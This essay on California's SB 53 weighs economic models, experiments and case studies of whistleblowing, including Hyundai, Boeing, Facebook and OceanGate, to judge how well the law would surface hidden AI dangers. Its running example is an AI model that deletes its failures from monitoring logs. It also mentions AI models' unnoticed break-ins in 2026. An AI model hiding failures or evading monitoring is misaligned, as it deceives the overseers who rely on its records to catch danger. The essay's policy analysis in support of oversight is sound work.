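Here *a* is how much a report raises the chance that someone fixes the problem, and *H* is how much the researcher cares about the harm this would avert. *q* is the chance that the company identifies the researcher, and *R* is how much retaliation would hurt the researcher. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) bases its version of *H* on the discomfort employees feel about undetected wrongdoing.

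SB 53 mostly changes the right-hand side. The right to sue lowers *R*, and the anonymous internal process lowers *q*. But *q* stays high if only six people have seen the logs, and *R* includes costs that a court can't easily undo. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, list coworkers' disapproval, ostracism and a stalled career as well as dismissal. They note that some retaliation, such as withholding a promotion, is opaque enough to escape whistleblower laws.

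The law changes the left-hand side less. It raises *a* somewhat by requiring a company to share internal reports with its directors, but the attorney general can't order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. The law doesn't change *H*, but *H* should be large for anyone who can use the danger ground, because only catastrophic dangers qualify. A researcher who fears a disaster might report even if *a* is only 1 percent. If the researcher thinks *a* is zero, no amount of protection gives them a reason to report. The AIWI survey's finding about distrust of the government is therefore important, even if the survey exaggerates that distrust.

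The formula treats *a* and *q* as independent, but they usually rise together, because acting on a report tends to reveal that someone made one.

### How a threat can silence a witness

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem with three players. An agent may be misbehaving. A monitor can tell a principal about it but can't prove it. The principal decides whether to intervene, and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

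A principal who responds too reliably to reports stops receiving them. If the principal intervenes after every report and only then, any intervention proves that the monitor reported, so the agent can threaten in advance to retaliate against the monitor if anyone investigates. The agent gives up almost nothing by making this threat, because if it works, the monitor stays silent, the principal doesn't intervene, and the agent never has to carry it out.

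The principal can do better by sometimes intervening without a report and sometimes not intervening after one, so that an intervention no longer proves the monitor reported. To keep the threat credible, the agent would have to punish the monitor even after interventions the monitor didn't prompt, and punishing loyal people hurts the agent too. The principal makes more mistakes in individual cases but gets information it otherwise wouldn't.

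Mechtenberg and colleagues note that Chassang and Padró i Miquel doubt that promising anonymity solves this, because few people usually know about the misconduct.

The effect of retaliation is harder to predict with several witnesses. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) finds that the threat of retaliation makes reports less informative when the witnesses' private information is negatively correlated, but more informative when it is positively correlated. The information held by the six people who saw the same logs is probably positively correlated. If one of them has seen the model hide its failures, the others probably have too, so an honest witness can expect support that someone with a mistaken or invented story can't. This is another reason to show safety findings to more people, which also makes the source of a report harder to guess.

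### Monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors

Applying Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model to SB 53's internal process is an inference, because they were not writing about AI companies. Here, the company's investigators and directors are the principal, the researcher is the monitor, and the manager responsible for the AI model is the agent.

The monthly update goes only to the researcher, but investigators need progress to report, and the obvious first step is to request the logs or interview the people who have seen them. If they do this two weeks after the researcher complained about the logs in a meeting, the manager can guess why. A duty to show progress every month encourages the kind of prompt, visible response that is risky in the model.

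The company could hide the reason for these inquiries by checking the monitoring records of a few randomly chosen models every month, whether or not anyone has complained. An investigation prompted by an employee's disclosure would then look like any other check. The disclosure is harder to hide in the quarterly report to officers and directors, because the report has to include it and the officer who approved the release may read it.

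The model's other recommendation, ignoring some reports, is much less attractive when the danger is a catastrophe. A tax office can reasonably let a few cheats go to protect its informants, but a company shouldn't ignore a warning about dozens of deaths for the same reason. It makes more sense to investigate every report and add checks that no report prompted. The attorney general could similarly send routine document requests to all large developers, so that a request prompted by a hotline call wouldn't stand out.

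### Protection based on belief and protection based on facts

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested whistleblower protection on 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Each session had 30 rounds, and in each round the participants formed new groups of four:

- The employer could break a rule to gain 50 points.
- The employee could ask for an investigation, and had to decide in advance what to do if the employer broke the rule and if the employer didn't.
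- The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked. Investigating an innocent employer or ignoring a guilty one cost the prosecutor 20 points, and catching a guilty one cost 10.
- A third party made no decisions but lost 70 points if the employer broke the rule, or 50 if the prosecutor caught it.

An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a 60-point fine. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a 40-point wage. About half of the employees were less productive than their replacements would have been, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them anyway.

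The researchers varied the conditions under which an employee could not be dismissed. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), an earlier version of the study, calls the two main approaches "belief-based" and "fact-based." Belief-based protection covered any employee who sent a report, while fact-based protection also required the prosecutor to investigate and find that the employer had broken the rule. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for less productive employees and the second for more productive ones.

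| | No protection | Belief-based | Fact-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who reported a guilty employer | 76%, 64% | 97%, 89% | 92%, 80% |
| Employees who reported an innocent employer | 23%, 14% | 81%, 38% | 19%, 5% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers who broke the rule | 38%, 42% | 39%, 56% | 20%, 46% |

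Belief-based protection produced more true reports but also far more false ones, especially from employees who expected to lose their jobs. Prosecutors responded by investigating a smaller share of reports. Thirty-eight percent of violations went undetected, compared with 29 percent when employees had no protection, and employers broke the rule no less often.

The 2017 version blamed the false reports and favored fact-based protection. The 2020 revision is more cautious, and the table shows why. Reports under fact-based protection were slightly more reliable than reports without protection, yet prosecutors investigated fewer of them. The prosecutors seem to have distrusted protected employees more than the evidence justified. Fact-based protection also had no clear advantage in deterrence over no protection, because the drop from 38 to 20 percent wasn't statistically significant.

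In another variation, replacements were no more productive than the less productive employees, so the employer had little reason to dismiss anyone except as retaliation. That seems closer to an AI company whose safety researchers are hard to replace. Belief-based protection raised the reporting of guilty employers from about half to more than 90 percent. Rule-breaking fell significantly, from 50 to 32 percent, among employers with less productive employees. False reports still rose, from about 5 percent to 61 and 48 percent.

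### Where SB 53 fits

SB 53 requires reasonable cause for protection and good faith for the internal process, and both standards depend on what the employee believes. The belief-based rule in the experiment was looser than either, because it protected employees who knew their employer was innocent. An employee who invents a danger to keep a job meets neither of SB 53's standards.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone can spot a made-up report. Mechtenberg and colleagues argue that reports often involve complex inside information, so even one without merit can look reasonable to a judge. Reports about a model's hidden behavior would often involve that kind of information. SB 53 therefore probably falls between the two rules in the experiment. Its internal process should attract fewer opportunistic reports, since an anonymous report can't protect its author from dismissal until the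 author gives up anonymity.

Fact-based protection would be a poor choice for the danger ground. In the laboratory, an investigation could establish for certain whether the employer had broken the rule, but no investigation can establish with that certainty that a model would have caused a disaster. A researcher could also be right about a serious risk that never leads to a disaster. The 2017 version includes a test in which investigations missed 30 percent of the rule-breaking. In that test, rule-breaking under fact-based protection rose from 20 to 32 percent and from 46 to 65 percent, though the evidence for these increases is weak.

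The 2020 revision declines to recommend the fact-based rule as policy, because proving a case can take years. It cites a geriatric nurse in Germany who truthfully reported her employer's misconduct. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled that she deserved protection.

The experiment's most useful lesson for SB 53 is probably that encouraging more employees to come forward may uncover no more than before if officials respond by taking each report less seriously.

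### Would paying whistleblowers help?

SB 53 doesn't pay whistleblowers. A reward would give employees another reason to report, and Butler and colleagues tested one in an experiment with 471 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants first solved puzzles in teams to build some loyalty. Each team then became a firm with a manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to increase a fund that all three shared, at the expense of six people who represented the public.

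In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, the employee also received a $5 reward for reporting, for a net gain of $2.50. In a 2017 version of their paper, the researchers reported that rewards significantly increased whistleblowing and did little to weaken other motives.

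In some conditions, Butler and colleagues also let members of the public send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The prospect of being judged encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when the public didn't. A misaligned model that hasn't hurt anyone yet is an example of the second case. People who can't see the danger may regard someone who reports it as a troublemaker, which gives SB 53's confidential channels one advantage over speaking publicly.

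Bigus and Momsen (2023) note in *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the research, that rewards can have unwanted effects. For example, Fiorin found in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* that payment can backfire when people feel it is wrong to be paid for harming a colleague.

A reward would also be hard to fit into SB 53. The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, pays whistleblowers up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation is $300,000. For a hypothetical researcher with $3 million in unvested shares, a 10 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of the same amount. Someone who reports a lawful danger would get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

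### What a report shows, and what silence shows

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much a report, or the absence of one, should change anyone's mind about a model. Suppose 5 percent of released models have a serious hidden danger. An employee reports the danger in 40 percent of those models, and mistakenly reports one in 4 percent of the models that have none.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that employees report 20 of the dangerous models and 38 of the safe ones. A reported model then has a 20 in 58 chance of being dangerous, or about 34 percent. Of the 942 models that employees don't report, 30 are dangerous, so an unreported model has about a 3 percent chance of being dangerous.

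A report raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous almost sevenfold, while the absence of a report lowers it only from 5 to 3 percent. Most of the dangerous models are among those that nobody reported, so a year without reports is weak evidence of safety.

Officials shouldn't dismiss this kind of report just because most are wrong. In this calculation, 38 of the 58 reports are mistaken, but a one-in-three chance of a serious danger is easily enough to justify an investigation.

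Better protection could make silence more informative even if it makes each report less so. Suppose it doubles the chance of a true report to 80 percent and triples the chance of a mistaken one to 12 percent. A report would then indicate a 26 percent chance of danger, down from 34 percent, but silence would lower the chance to about 1 percent. Investigators would have 154 reports to read instead of 58, so better protection helps only if they have the staff and patience to keep reading them.

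This reasoning assumes that employees have some chance of noticing the danger. If nobody has looked for it, a dangerous model produces no more reports than a safe one, and the absence of reports leaves the estimate at 5 percent. This happened at Anthropic before July 2026, when its models' break-ins had gone unnoticed for months. The public can infer even less from silence, because employees may have made confidential reports.

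In the Hamburg experiment, employees' silence sometimes hid violations. Without protection, about 40 percent of employers broke the rule. Among those whose employees stayed silent, 20 percent had still broken it, even though the employees always knew the truth and usually reported it.

### How far students resemble AI researchers

The participants in both experiments had little to lose. They earned an average of €21 in Hamburg and $29 in Santa Barbara. In Hamburg, dismissal cost an employee about €2.70 if that round counted toward their pay. An AI researcher could lose a job, unvested shares and the goodwill of a small professional community. The report could also reduce the value of the researcher's remaining shares even if the company doesn't retaliate, and no protection against retaliation covers that loss.

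The students also had an easier judgment to make. They knew whether the employer had broken a rule, while the researcher has to decide whether deleted log entries point to a catastrophe. Many employees in AIWI's survey doubted that they could assess such risks. The reporting rates in Hamburg are therefore probably much higher than they would be among AI researchers.

The rates of false reporting are probably too high as well. Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where they can damage the reputation and job prospects of the person who makes them. AI researchers who can easily find another job also have less reason to invent a danger in order to keep their current one.

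The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over than their size. Protection and rewards both made people more willing to report when the stakes were tiny, and large stakes are unlikely to reverse that. But modestly reducing the harm from retaliation may change nothing for someone with millions of dollars at risk.

Prosecutors could distrust reports from protected employees even more outside the laboratory, where feedback can be slower. The students playing prosecutors learned after every round whether they had been right to investigate, and they still investigated too few of these reports. A state lawyer who sets aside a true warning about an AI model may not learn of the mistake for years.

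## What whistleblowing has revealed in other industries

Unlike the students in those experiments, employees in other industries have risked their careers to report fraud and dangerous products. Researchers have used lawsuits, inspection records and hotline data to study what happened after those reports.

This evidence shows how many known problems came to light because of an employee, and whether more people report when reporting does them less harm or brings larger rewards. It doesn't show how often insiders expose a hidden danger, because nobody can count the dangers that were never exposed.

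### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 class actions that shareholders filed from 1996 to 2004. They kept only cases against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed dismissed cases, settlements under $3 million and a few other categories. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who first exposed it.

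Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent. The researchers think employees expose more because they come across evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it.

The study credits only whoever acted first. For Enron that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press usually calls Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower. By the same rule, Hugging Face would get credit for exposing the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, and the employees who later described their warnings to the New York Times wouldn't count. The researchers acknowledge that some employees may have secretly tipped off the journalist or regulator who got the credit, so 17 percent is probably too low.

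Of the 17 employees who gave their names, 14 (82 percent) said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities as a result. In 2002, Congress strengthened protection for people who report corporate fraud, but the study found no evidence that this changed how many frauds employees exposed. The study had only about two years of data after the change, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

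The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent after a new standard made them more responsible for detecting fraud. So assigning people to look for fraud may expose more of it than protecting those who happen to notice it. SB 53 doesn't assign outside auditors to look for wrongdoing. The San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers removed third-party auditing from the bill before it passed.

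### Internal hotlines and later lawsuits

The largest dataset, used in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), contains nearly two million internal reports collected by a company that runs hotlines for more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

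CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft. It compares firms one standard deviation apart in how actively they use their hotlines, roughly the difference between an average firm and one more active than five-sixths of the others. The more active firm had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. Its employees didn't make noticeably more reports to regulators.

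Stubben and Welch's explanation is that hotlines let managers fix problems before anyone sues. They point out that if reports simply reflected how much was going wrong, firms with more reports should have been sued more. That is a good argument against that reading, but a well-run company may both encourage its staff to use the hotline and give people fewer reasons to sue. In the draft, they found that firms that actively used their hotlines were more profitable and, in a subsample, had stronger corporate governance. Forcing a badly run company to install a hotline might therefore achieve much less than these figures suggest.

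AI developers don't currently publish counts of internal complaints, but the study does give a reason to interpret such counts carefully. If one developer reported forty complaints a year and another reported none, the second wouldn't necessarily be safer.

### When reporting costs less

Workplace safety offers better evidence of causation. Employee complaints trigger more than half of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

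When US states sharply increased unemployment benefits, which makes being fired less costly, employees filed more safety complaints, and OSHA found more violations and imposed more penalties (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos 2020). The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Employees don't choose when their state raises benefits, so this is closer to an experiment than the hotline study. A state might still raise benefits when other things are changing in its workplaces. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, another abstract of the research, rules out the possibility that the benefits themselves led to more misconduct.

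According to the same abstract, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by an estimated 36.9 percent. SB 53 should have a smaller effect because it gives employees a right to sue after they lose their jobs. Unemployment benefits also replace much more of a factory worker's pay than of an AI researcher's.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied a rule that state courts adopted at different times. It bars employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. They credit the rule with 14 percent of the decline in fatal workplace injuries between 1979 and 1994. Some of this effect may have come from injured workers claiming compensation rather than from whistleblowers. Protections passed by legislatures also improved safety,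 but only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

By that standard, SB 53's $10,000 maximum penalty for retaliation looks far too low. The court-made rule is more encouraging, because California already has it.

Publicity also seems to encourage whistleblowing. OSHA issues press releases about safety violations whose penalties exceed a cutoff, and Heese and Leonelli (2025) compared places on either side of that cutoff in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. Using 554 press releases and a database of more than a million tips, they found that a press release increased tips from the same industry and county by about 15 percent. Many of the extra tips had substance, since they led to an estimated 205 more inspections and 914 more violations. The effect came mostly from press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program and from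 those that the news media covered, and it faded after about six months.

This is a preliminary draft, and at least one figure needs correcting. It lists 191 fewer injuries as a result of the press releases, but the reported effect of 0.48 percent would mean only about two fewer.

Heese and Leonelli also cite a 2023 survey of almost 4,000 employees, in which about half thought regulators were uninterested in acting against companies or unable to. AIWI's survey found even more distrust among AI company insiders, though it asked a different question. In the 2023 survey, 59 percent expected someone to disclose their identity even if they reported anonymously. If California's attorney general ever wins a case that began with an employee's report, announcing the win without identifying the employee could be one of the easiest ways to get more reports.

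### What rewards do outside the laboratory

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, but 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees can more often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries, though health care workers might also feel a stronger duty to speak up.

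Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested the effect of rewards more directly, using over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions had made these suits more lucrative in some parts of the country at different times. After the decisions, courts in those areas received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average allegation, and a slightly larger share of suits ended in settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, investigations would probably have been quicker and settlements less common. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have raised the issue inside the company first.

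In a 2019 version of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos reported that only 30 percent of cases settled and that half of the whistleblowers had gone to their employer first.

Dey and colleagues also traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers. In their lawsuits, more than a third said the company had fired them, and only 21 percent reported no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in just 6 percent of cases. Over the long term, whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6 percent lower than that of similar colleagues, or about $6,500, against an expected reward of about $140,000. Dey and colleagues estimated income from people's neighborhoods, which wouldn't reveal the loss of a large block of shares. For an AI researcher with $3 million in unvested equity, $140,000 would replace less than 5 percent of it.

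McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* summarizes research by the accounting scholar Ronghuo Zheng, who argues that oversized payouts can discourage internal communication and delay fixes. Dey and colleagues didn't find that larger rewards discouraged internal reporting, but they studied moderate increases. On balance, the field evidence supports rewards more clearly than it supports legal protection alone, at least for fraud that leads to a large penalty whistleblowers can share in.

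### The Hyundai engineer

In August 2016, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea took documents about the company's Theta II engines to the US auto safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Parts in these engines could break, stalling the car and sometimes starting a fire. The regulator doesn't name the engineer, but Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021) identifies him as Kim Gwang-ho.

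Hyundai had already recalled some cars with these engines in 2015. According to NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination*, Kim gave the agency information about Hyundai's failure to report the safety risks on time and its misrepresentation of the defect's causes and scope in that recall. He also gave information about Hyundai's sister company, Kia, which had issued its recall late and filed inaccurate reports. He had raised his concerns inside Hyundai, which rebuffed him. Much of his information came from an internal quality team whose role NHTSA hadn't understood, and he spent several years explaining documents and how the company made decisions.

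NHTSA opened two investigations in May 2017, nine months after Kim's visit. In November 2020 it announced settlements with combined penalties of $210 million over late recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles. The companies paid $81 million up front, had to spend $56 million on safety measures, and would owe the remaining $73 million only under certain conditions. NHTSA also required each company to hire an independent auditor who would report directly to the agency. A year later, Kim received $24.3 million, which was 30 percent of what the government had collected and the maximum award allowed.

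Kim's role in the inquiry is about as clear as a whistleblower's role gets. NHTSA wrote that his information was "a primary impetus" for the inquiry and that it probably wouldn't have learned some of it without him. The agency had some reason to stress his importance because it was justifying the maximum award, but it also credited its own investigators. How many later recalls are due to him is less clear. NBC Philadelphia's *US Regulators Award Hyundai-Kia Whistleblower $24M in Engine Recall Case* (2021) includes an advocacy group's count of 31 fire and engine recalls by Hyundai and Kia since 2015, covering over 8.4 million vehicles, but some of these came before his visit.

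If SB 53's danger test had applied to engines, Kim's disclosure might well have failed it, because each fire was a separate incident far below the catastrophic threshold. He would have had a stronger claim to protection if he had reported the violations, since late and inaccurate recall reports broke the law.

His case also seems to be unusual. Any employee or contractor of a carmaker, supplier or dealership can report to NHTSA, but NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* lists only this one award since Congress created the rewards in 2015. Other tips may have led to recalls but not to a penalty above $1 million, which a reward requires.

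### Boeing before and after the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal accident investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair without recording it.

Insiders had been reporting problems at Boeing to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for years. In 2017 John Barnett, a quality manager at the company's 787 factory in South Carolina, complained that defective parts had gone missing and might have ended up in aircraft. Boeing rejected his account. An FAA review confirmed part of it, finding that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and the agency ordered Boeing to correct this. But no one is publicly known to have told the FAA about the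 door plug's missing bolts before the accident. A warning like Barnett's could show that the company kept poor records, but not which aircraft would fail.

After the accident, whistleblower reports to the FAA about Boeing rose from about a dozen in all of 2023 to more than a hundred in the first half of 2024. Boeing's factories can't have become ten times worse in a few months, so employees who had stayed silent probably now expected someone to listen, much as employees respond to OSHA's press releases. The low number in 2023 was therefore very weak evidence that little was wrong.

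Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, was among those who went to the FAA that January. He said the company had left gaps between sections of the 787's fuselage that were wider than its own limit of five thousandths of an inch, and that this could wear the aircraft out early. Boeing replied that tests simulating far more flights than a 787 makes in service had shown no such fatigue. The FAA investigated, and Salehpour testified to the Senate in April.

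The door plug failure prompted the FAA to inspect the factories, ground similar planes and cap the number of 737 Max aircraft that Boeing could build each month. The FAA already had the power to do this, but employees' earlier reports had not led to these measures.

### Facebook's research on teenagers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left the company in 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2021, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit people's mental health. Other documents described a program that exempted millions of prominent accounts from normal enforcement. Facebook had told its Oversight Board that the program affected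 only a small number of decisions.

Facebook said the slide was misleading. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who already struggled with body image, and girls who struggled with the other issues in the survey more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. So the documents showed what the company's researchers had written, but not how much harm Instagram caused.

The SEC could punish Facebook for misleading investors but couldn't make it change Instagram, and no SEC penalty is publicly known to have resulted from Haugen's complaints. Her public disclosure had more effect. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram within weeks, and that November a group of state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Dozens of states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in 2023.

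Of these cases, Haugen's is the most similar to the researcher's finding about the model that deletes its failures. The company had studied its own product, learned something unwelcome and didn't publish it. Her case also shows that Bonta's office can act on that kind of evidence under laws other than SB 53, though a newspaper had already made much of hers public.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for what whistleblowers have in common. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports them. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and include Barnett's. Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each, mostly reading interviews and news articles, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing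 and what followed. Beri and Baker gave a range where the evidence was unclear.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| The whistleblower was an insider | At least 90% |
| Moral reasons were part of the motive | At least 87% |
| Money was part of the motive | 27% |
| The first report went outside the organization | 50% |
| The last report went outside the organization | At least 83% |
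| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lack of trust that anyone would act was a deterrent | 40–83% |

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who reported successfully and became well known for it. This badly distorts the figure for anonymity, since people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. Even if the sample of 30 were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 percent. The shift from internal to external reports is more believable because it matches earlier research. It also suggests that an AI developer that handles the first report badly should be prepared for another.

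Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that pays people a share of any penalty. They model the share on the SEC's 10 to 30 percent but would set it higher for AI because whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers. They also want penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. Only four people in their sample used a process that could have paid them, so the evidence for rewards comes mostly from other studies, including laboratory experiments.

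To protect whistleblowers, they recommend banning retaliation, allowing anonymous reporting and offering witness protection to people who receive threats of violence. Four of the 30 people in their sample had received death threats. Their data can't show that protection would bring more people forward, because everyone in the sample came forward anyway. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos provide better evidence that it would.

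They also recommend proper staffing. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 people, and critics say the 30 to 50 employees who sort the tips are far too few. California's attorney general will probably receive too few AI reports for volume to be a problem, but the office will need staff who can tell serious reports from mistaken ones. Beri and Baker note that violations of AI rules may not be "obvious or clear-cut" even to the employee, and suggest an advisory body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause.

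### What the regulators could do that California can't

The agencies in the three product cases had very different powers, as the next table shows.

| Who received the report | Can it examine the product? | Can it order a change? | Can it punish the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA (Hyundai and Kia) | Yes | Yes, by ordering a recall | Yes |
| FAA (Boeing) | Yes, inside the factory | Yes, by grounding aircraft or limiting production | Yes |
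| SEC (Facebook) | No, but it can demand records | No | Yes, for misleading investors |
| California attorney general (AI developers, under SB 53) | No, but the office can demand records | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

The attorney general's position is closest to the SEC's. Hyundai's engineer got results partly because NHTSA had investigators who understood engines and the power to make the company act on what they learned. An AI researcher with equally good documents would be giving them to an office with much less technical expertise and much less power to compel action.

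Evidence about AI models is also harder to judge. NHTSA could count stalled engines, and the disputed gaps in the 787 had a limit in thousandths of an inch. But there is no agreed number of deleted failures that makes a model dangerous. If a model hides 3 failures in every 1,000 tasks, experts could reasonably disagree about whether this is an early attempt to escape oversight or a harmless quirk of training.

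A case in Beri and Baker's sample shows what can happen when a product has no accepted standard. In 2018 David Lochridge, who managed marine operations at OceanGate, warned that the hull of the company's experimental submersible, the Titan, might not be safe. The company fired him, and he complained to OSHA. OceanGate had chosen not to seek outside certification for the vessel, and its chief executive dismissed such concerns as an obstacle to innovation. No agency stopped the dives. The Titan imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board.

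Evidence about what a company knew is easier to use than evidence about how dangerous a product is. Kim's documents helped NHTSA show that Hyundai and Kia knew of a defect before they filed their recalls. Haugen's documents showed that Facebook's researchers had reached conclusions that its executives left out of their public statements. Lochridge had mainly his engineering judgment, which OceanGate could reject. If an AI researcher has dated proof that executives knew about the deletions, a state lawyer can use it without having to decide how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe.

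Even then, the case may take longer than the model's time on the market. More than four years passed between Kim's visit to NHTSA and the penalties, but the recalls were still worthwhile because people keep cars for a decade or more. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra in about seven months. If the attorney general took four years to investigate the model that deletes its failures, its developer might have replaced it several times by then, possibly with models that behave the same way.
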